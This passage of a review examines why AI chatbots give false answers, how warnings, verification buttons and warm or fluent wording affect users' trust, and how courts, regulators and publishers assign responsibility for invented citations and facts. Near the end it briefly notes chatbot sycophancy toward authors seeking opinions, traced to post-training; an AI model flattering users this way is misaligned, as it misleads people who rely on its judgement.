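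A more recent experiment compared a warning with a tool for checking. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and it came with one of four kinds of help:

- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
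- a button that people could press to see whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which people had to press before they could continue

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that the icon alone did not lower it. When pressing the button was optional, nearly half pressed it.

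Everyone in the compulsory-button group had to press the button, which guards against the possibility that people who choose to press it are more sceptical to begin with. A bigger limitation is that every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counts as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether people who check still trust true answers. People probably also used the optional button more than they would in daily life, since each had only one answer to check.

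Kelley and colleagues asked people what else they would like to know, and some wanted a quick way to check answers. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?" Users can't learn this from a general warning, but they can partly work it out from an explanation of errors. Companies could also measure and publish error rates for different kinds of question, which would help users without teaching them about tokens or training.

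### What people do with right and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues' experiment is a better test of appropriate trust because it included both right and wrong chatbot answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with four possible answers. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six chatbot answers each person saw were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search Google, or use any other website. With their consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they opened, so the results don't depend on what they remembered or admitted.

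Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for every question, and 63 never opened one. Whether someone looked outside AI depended mostly on the person and hardly varied between questions. People were no more likely to do it when the chatbot was wrong.

Checking may also have been easier to encourage here than in everyday life. The search button was next to the chatbot, participants had nothing else to do, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. Even so, about a third never opened an ordinary web page.

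The table, calculated from the published results, shows how several factors were related to what people did. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved. The first four rows compare an average rating with a moderately high one (one standard deviation above average). An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Factor | Agreeing with a right answer | Agreeing with a wrong answer | Opening a non-AI page |
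|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | 1.72* | 2.03* | 0.07* |
| Question seems harder for the chatbot | 0.21* | 0.15* | 1.51* |
| More familiar with the topic | 1.42* | 1.52* | 0.75 |
| More knowledge of chatbots, by own rating | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| Warm chatbot instead of a neutral one | 1.93 | 2.05* | 0.55 |

None of these factors made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. People who trusted chatbots accepted more of both, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected more of both. Participants could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since the odds of agreeing were about three times as high when the chatbot was right.

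Yazan and colleagues suggest that people may be worse than they think at judging when a chatbot is accurate. Their experiment can't establish this, because they decided at random which participants saw the right answer to a question and which saw the wrong one, so a question's difficulty didn't indicate whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Even someone who knew exactly why chatbots struggle with such questions would have had to check the answers to find the three wrong ones. In ordinary use, where chatbots fail more often on some subjects than others, the same knowledge might help people spot wrong answers.

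Participants also rated trust, difficulty and familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answers. Someone who had looked up an answer and found it wrong would naturally rate the question as hard for the chatbot and might trust chatbots less afterwards. So the table shows which attitudes and choices went together, but not whether the attitudes caused the choices. The exception is warmth, which the researchers assigned at random.

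In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. This casts doubt on the common rule of not checking an answer when you know the subject well enough to judge it, which one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they might follow. People may feel familiar with a subject without knowing the particular fact, and reading a confident answer could itself make the subject feel more familiar.

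People who rated their knowledge of chatbots more highly had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but they weren't significantly less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. Their knowledge may have helped them more in finding the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's than in noticing that the chatbot was wrong. The questionnaire asked how familiar people were with seven topics related to AI and chatbots, so it doesn't show whether they could explain an error.

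Checking didn't guarantee a correct answer either, as people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. But this result depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily have appeared to support it. A search should help more when a question has a clear answer on a reliable page, such as the date of a public holiday.

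Opening other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy overall. The association was significant only when the first chatbot was right, so a second chatbot may have been most useful for confirming correct answers. The first chatbot's answers contained working links to its sources, but these made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened.

### Fluent, friendly and long answers

A person with a good explanation still has to apply it while reading an answer that sounds right. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people found false health information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. They found that the conversational style had this effect by making people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine without judgement or feeling.

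Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot began its answers with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting one from the warm chatbot. The effect on right answers was nearly the same size, though it narrowly missed significance. So although the researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers, warmth probably makes people agree more in general. It had no significant effect on how many questions they got right.

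In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, however, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that they were less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite. This doesn't directly contradict the other two experiments, because politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different things. But it does mean that designers can't assume a ruder or colder chatbot would make people more careful.

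Fluency can also make up for errors when users rate an AI system. Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Because the systems differed in both style and accuracy, the equal ratings don't prove that users missed the errors. They may have noticed some but liked the eloquent style enough to rate that system just as highly. Either way, someone choosing between the two systems by these ratings would have no reason to pick the accurate one.

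Expertise doesn't remove the effect of style. For *Plausibility as Failure*, three members of the research team, all academics who study communication technologies, assessed answers from four chatbots. Although they knew the study was about errors, they tended to give higher marks to longer answers and to answers with more references, whether or not the references were reliable. They also complained that some complete answers were too short.

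In one task, the chatbots had to plan a journey to a meeting. DeepSeek's answer cited no source for the timetable and left no spare time at the destination. One assessor gave it the lowest mark for relevance, another a middling mark, and the third the highest. In another task, Gemini correctly replied that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed related UNESCO changes. The researchers considered the list misleading, but none of the three assessors reported it. This case is debatable, since some readers would find the extra information useful.

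Three people are too few to show how experts behave, and the assessors had long answers and complicated forms to work through, so fatigue probably explains some of their lapses. The study also had no untrained group for comparison, so the assessors may still have done better than people without their training. But the results do suggest that knowing about chatbot errors, and even looking for them, isn't enough when the reader doesn't compare the answer with a source. The researchers mention earlier work in which more knowledgeable users were less inclined to accept a system's answers automatically, and acknowledge that their own assessors often didn't show this caution.

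### The experiment nobody has run

A better explanation could plausibly lead to better checking, but nobody seems to have tested this by teaching people why chatbots make mistakes and then measuring whether they relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Pope and Tedre recorded how a lesson changed students' explanations, and Lincroft and colleagues tested what people understood after using their teaching tools. Yazan and colleagues measured reliance, but without teaching participants anything.

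Telling people about a possible cause of errors, without teaching them how it works, may do very little. When 508 people received information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from a chatbot, a disclaimer about its uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. But such a disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so unlike a lesson about rare facts, it gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

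A blog post by 4TU Ethics and Technology, *I know very well, but all the same…*, argues that AI literacy won't protect people from chatbots. The experiments on style give this view some support, because friendly or fluent wording affects people even when they have every opportunity to check. The fact that the academics rewarded long answers also supports it.

The evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that explanations are useless. Liao and Sundar showed participants a false answer without teaching them which kinds of answer to doubt. Such teaching couldn't have helped participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers had made the errors unpredictable. Both experiments show that people often accept wrong answers, but neither was a fair test of whether a good explanation would prevent this.

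A lesson would probably work best if it connected the cause of an error to a particular check. "Models predict likely text" is true of every answer, so a person could learn it and change nothing. A person who learns "Models often invent references, so open each one before you cite it" knows when to check and what to do. The rule to open each reference might work just as well without the cause. The cause would be worth including if it helped people with cases the rule doesn't mention, such as an invented quotation or the birthday of a little-known scientist.

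Even then, a lesson would help some people more than others. It could change the mind of someone who trusts a chatbot because they think it has read the entire internet. Someone who skips checking to save time would benefit more from a faster way to check.

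## Whom each explanation holds responsible

People who explain an error usually also have some idea of who should have prevented it. If they think ChatGPT invented a birthday because its training text lacked the date, they may blame the company that collected the text. If they think the question was badly worded, they will probably blame the user. The table lists the remedy and the responsible party that most naturally go with each explanation, along with the evidence that people make the connection.

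| Explanation | Remedy | Who would have to act | Evidence for the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or missing training data | Correct the text or add to it | Companies that collect the text | Argued, and some study participants called it an excuse |
| Predicting likely text | Add searches and checks where the truth matters | Companies that deploy the chatbot | Argued |
| Tests that reward guessing | Penalise wrong answers | People who set the tests | Argued by Kalai and colleagues |
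| A bad prompt | Reword the question | The user | Observed in conversations and comments |
| Hallucination | None in particular | Perhaps nobody | Argued, but an experiment on humanlike wording found no clear shift in blame |

The prompt is the only explanation for which researchers have observed people assigning responsibility as expected. Some ChatGPT users in Erdal's study reworded their requests after a wrong answer. In the apology study by Ashktorab and colleagues, some participants blamed the user for the wrong reservation time. Some also thought the chatbot was avoiding responsibility when it attributed gender bias to its training set. This is evidence against the idea that people who attribute an error to bad data simply blame whoever collected the data.

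Knowing the cause of an error doesn't settle who is responsible for it. A chatbot may get a private person's birthday wrong partly because the date is missing from its training text. Nobody did anything wrong by leaving the date out, and few people would want a company to collect everybody's birthday to fill the gap. It is more reasonable to ask that the chatbot answer "I don't know", which is a matter for post-training and testing.

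The choice between data and prediction also matters less for blame when one company collects the text, trains the model and runs the chatbot. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT, so it is responsible under either explanation. The choice matters more when a bank or an airline builds a chatbot on another company's model. A user harmed by a guess would find it hard to hold a test's designers to account, because many of them have no dealings with chatbot users and developers choose which test scores to pursue.

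### Who Americans think should act

The best evidence on what people think comes from *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University survey of 960 people in the United States, conducted in August 2025. The researchers gave each participant one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The scenarios were based on real incidents and covered 12 kinds of failure, with two scenarios for each. In one, the user asks about a property line dispute, and Waso cites a nonexistent local law that lets the user move a fence by two feet. In another, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts for a friend with a nut allergy.

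Half of the participants read only the situation, without the failure, and described something that could go wrong. Hallucination came up in 26.7% of their answers, and otherwise unsatisfactory output, such as text that sounded robotic, in 27.8%. Participants rarely mentioned problems with how companies collect and use data. People who didn't use generative AI raised these problems more often, and one wrote that it is "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". But only about 60 participants were non-users, so this difference depends on very few people.

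These results don't show that people rarely blame training data for errors. The data collection category covered matters such as copying paywalled articles or revealing someone's phone number, while biased or poor-quality data had its own category. Participants also had to say what might go wrong, not why, so one who wrote that Waso might make up a law could have had any explanation in mind.

At the end, all participants said who should address the potential harms of generative AI. They answered in their own words and could name several parties.

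| Who should act | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

About 30% of participants wanted several parties to share the work. Participants tended to want companies and governments to deal with data collection, missing safeguards, and energy and water use. They wanted users to check answers and avoid relying on AI too much. So people match different kinds of failure to different parties, but Li and colleagues did not test whether a person's explanation of an error predicts whom they hold responsible.

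The 11.6% probably understates how many people would hold a user responsible for an unchecked false answer, because the question covered every harm, including job losses and environmental damage, which users can't prevent by checking answers. Responses also depend on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues cite a survey by David and colleagues in which American adults assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to companies, and a study by Lima and colleagues in which people mostly blamed developers or users for harm done by algorithms.

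The sample also leans heavily towards people who use AI. It came from Prolific, and the invitation mentioned generative AI in its title. Of the participants, 93% used at least one such tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. The researchers recruited a sample that matched the country in age, sex and ethnicity, but they had to replace 20 people who had read a wrong description, and they don't claim the final sample is representative. The percentages indicate what American AI users think, but may not hold for Americans in general or for people in other countries.

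### Lawyers and invented court cases

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for particular errors, and they have mostly done so without asking why the model made them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury filed a document that cited several court decisions invented by ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

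Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, told the court he had thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere" and could not be making cases up. This lookup theory, the most popular answer in the Searchlight poll, helped him dismiss a clear warning. When he searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, he supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get. Someone who thought ChatGPT produced likely text would have had the simpler explanation that it had made the case up.

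Schwartz may have had more doubts than he admitted, since he gave this account in his own defense and Castel found another of his statements not credible. The text of *Varghese* should also have worried him. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the case starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese but turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about being refused a seat on an overbooked flight.

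The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He based his decision on lawyers' existing duty to make sure their filings are accurate, and on how these lawyers behaved after Avianca reported that it couldn't find the cases. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon afterwards. The duty to check also applied to Peter LoDuca, who signed the document but had not used ChatGPT. He had read the text for style and grammar, looked up none of the cases and trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

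A Nebraska case separates a lawyer's duty to check citations from the cause of the errors even more clearly. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the state's Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer couldn't explain the citations and denied using generative AI to write that section. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court did not decide where they came from. It removed them, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must check their citations whether or not they use AI. A private database of AI failures still listed the case, apparently on the assumption that invented citations must come from a chatbot.

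Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), in the journal of the American Bar Association, reports that he had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026. Charlotin counts decisions, and in *AI Hallucination Cases* he generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, though he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. His count therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed.

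The number of cases per quarter appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first weeks of the fourth. The real fall is probably smaller, because Charlotin finds some decisions late and will presumably find more from the latest quarters. His database had 1,455 cases in mid-May, and he added 879 over the next six months or so. If decisions were spread evenly over the second quarter, only about 700 of the cases in his database date from those six months, so the other 180 or so must be older decisions he had missed.

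Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and considers invented citations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, developers have done more to solve the problem than courts have by punishing people who failed to check. But people still need to check citations, even with better tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research products that use retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

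Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer. Many of them use AI because they can't get a lawyer, so it is harder to argue that they should have known better. Courts have not treated them all alike. In 2023 a court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited fictitious cases but did not penalise him, while a court in Maine dismissed a complaint and ordered the person who brought it to pay legal costs. Making citations easier to check may be a fairer remedy for these people, and the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for comparing citations with real court records.

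### Companies and what their users knew

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

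The case went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but he saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

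Moffatt v. Air Canada is the case closest to the arguments about blaming the machine, and the tribunal completely rejected the argument for doing so. The case is weaker evidence about language models, because the chatbot may not have been one. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how it worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT was released. Rivers didn't need to know how it worked, because his reasoning would cover a model that predicted the wrong words, a search that found an old policy or an employee who typed a mistake into a script. The airline also referred to contract terms that might have protected it but never produced them, and a better-prepared company might do so.

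OpenAI, the maker of a general chatbot, had more success in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that the radio host Mark Walters brought in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. Tedone (2026) writes that ChatGPT invented a summary after Riehl had tried several times to get a real one. This summary falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation.

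Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The judge decided that a reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's accusation that way, according to the order quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and knew from experience that it can produce "flat-out fictional responses". The lawsuit he had asked it about was also more recent than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he had confirmed that the accusation was false.

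Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. This is the legal version of the view that predicting likely text inevitably produces errors, so whoever deploys the predictor is at fault for them. The judge rejected the argument because it would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and OpenAI's expert testified, without challenge, that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce errors. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

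A better-prepared claimant might have a stronger negligence case. Someone harmed by a model that often guesses could argue that a more careful design was available, since some current models guess far less often. Goldman foresees difficulty because courts would judge a market leader such as OpenAI by an industry standard that it largely sets itself.

The two cases had different outcomes mainly because of what each reader believed and had reason to believe. Moffatt trusted an airline's website about its own fares and spent money as a result. Riehl was wary of the product he used, which came with warnings, and he didn't believe its answer. Neither case settles what would happen if an ordinary user believed an invented accusation and repeated it, because rulings by a Georgia trial court and a Canadian small-claims tribunal don't bind most other courts.

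The ruling for OpenAI gives companies a reason to display warnings. AEI (2025), an American think tank, welcomes this and argues that the ruling also encourages companies to reduce errors through research and training. But a warning can protect a company in court without making users more careful. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon did not lower trust in false health information. Companies may also be tempted to keep warnings discreet, since users dislike them. As more people learn that chatbots invent things, companies may find it easier to argue that no reasonable person would have believed an answer, though many users are less aware of this than Riehl was.

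### Invented facts as inaccurate data

European privacy law offers another way to hold a developer responsible. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data to keep that data accurate. In March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had produced a false story in which he murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story contained his full name and real details about his life.

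An earlier complaint, from April 2024, was about a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for a public figure, the same kind of error as Adam Kalai's invented birthdays. noyb's *AI hallucinations* reports that when OpenAI was asked for a correction, it argued that it couldn't correct the data. This makes sense if the model had no reliable date to begin with. Unlike a database, a model that produces a different date each time has no single entry to correct.

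The legal claim does not depend on the database idea, however. The complaint about Holmen concerns processing that "results in inaccurate outputs", which could apply whether the model had stored a falsehood or generated a new one. According to Euronews (2025), noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model so that it no longer produced inaccurate results. Deletion fits the idea that the error is a stored record, while fine-tuning, which is further training, fits the statistical account because it changes what the model is likely to write.

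OpenAI replied that the complaint was about an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added web search. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the false story about Holmen stopped appearing after an update, and that noyb also attributes this to web search. If so, the same model might still invent a crime when it answers without searching.

Regulators have not yet settled the matter. In October 2026, *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was now handling the complaint about Holmen. The article argues that an invented statement counts as personal data only if it appears factual. The Georgia court's decision also depended on whether a reader would take the statement as fact. If regulators treat warnings as that court did, a company could cite its warnings to argue that its invented statements were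 obviously unreliable. The GDPR's accuracy duty would then protect people much less.

### Rules for authors and staff

Academic publishers mostly hold the author responsible for errors in AI-assisted work, and require authors to disclose their use of AI and check their citations. Lin agrees with these requirements but thinks publishers often misdescribe the technology when they give reasons for them. The review looks at selected passages, as they stood on 1 April 2026, from SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA). These examples can't show how common such wording is among publishers.

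Apart from the warnings about training dates and implausible science, Lin criticises three passages:

- SAGE and the APS warn that a model may reproduce large pieces of existing text. Lin thinks this encourages people to picture a lookup table and to overlook uncredited paraphrases and borrowed arguments, which are more common.
- The APA warns that the company running an AI system will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin objects that this depends on how each product stores and reuses information.
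- SAGE and the APS state that models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin would prefer evidence about how well a particular system does a particular task.

The objection to the APA's warning is accurate but not very useful to an author with a confidential manuscript, who often can't find out what a product stores. Assuming that the company can read the manuscript is a sensible precaution. The passage on creative and critical thinking is a better target for criticism, because an author could accept or reject it without learning which answers to check. Lin also notes that the policies hardly mention post-training. An author who asks a chatbot for an opinion on a paper would therefore get no warning about sycophancy, which Sharpton and colleagues trace to that stage.

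Better-worded policies might change little. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, few authors disclosed it, and journals with a policy had about as much of it as journals without one. But the analysis measured AI-assisted writing, so it doesn't show whether the policies reduced false citations.

Lin makes a similar criticism of courts. After *Mata v. Avianca*, some judges ordered lawyers to disclose or certify any use of AI, although their concern was invented sources. UNC Law Library describes a more precise rule, adopted by a state court in 2026, under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This rule requires no theory of how language models work, and it would have covered the lawyer who trusted ChatGPT, the one who trusted his colleague, and the Nebraska lawyer whose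 false citations nobody could explain.

The European Union's AI Act makes employers partly responsible for what their staff understand. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that the people operating those systems for them have sufficient "AI literacy". The duty took effect on 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage such measures, so the 2024 wording may no longer be the law.

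Article 4, as adopted, doesn't specify which explanation of errors people should learn. An employer could try to comply by teaching staff to write better prompts, explaining how models predict text, or training them to open every reference before citing it. The duty covers people who work with AI on an organisation's behalf, so it would not have required anyone to teach Moffatt, a customer, that a chatbot could be wrong.
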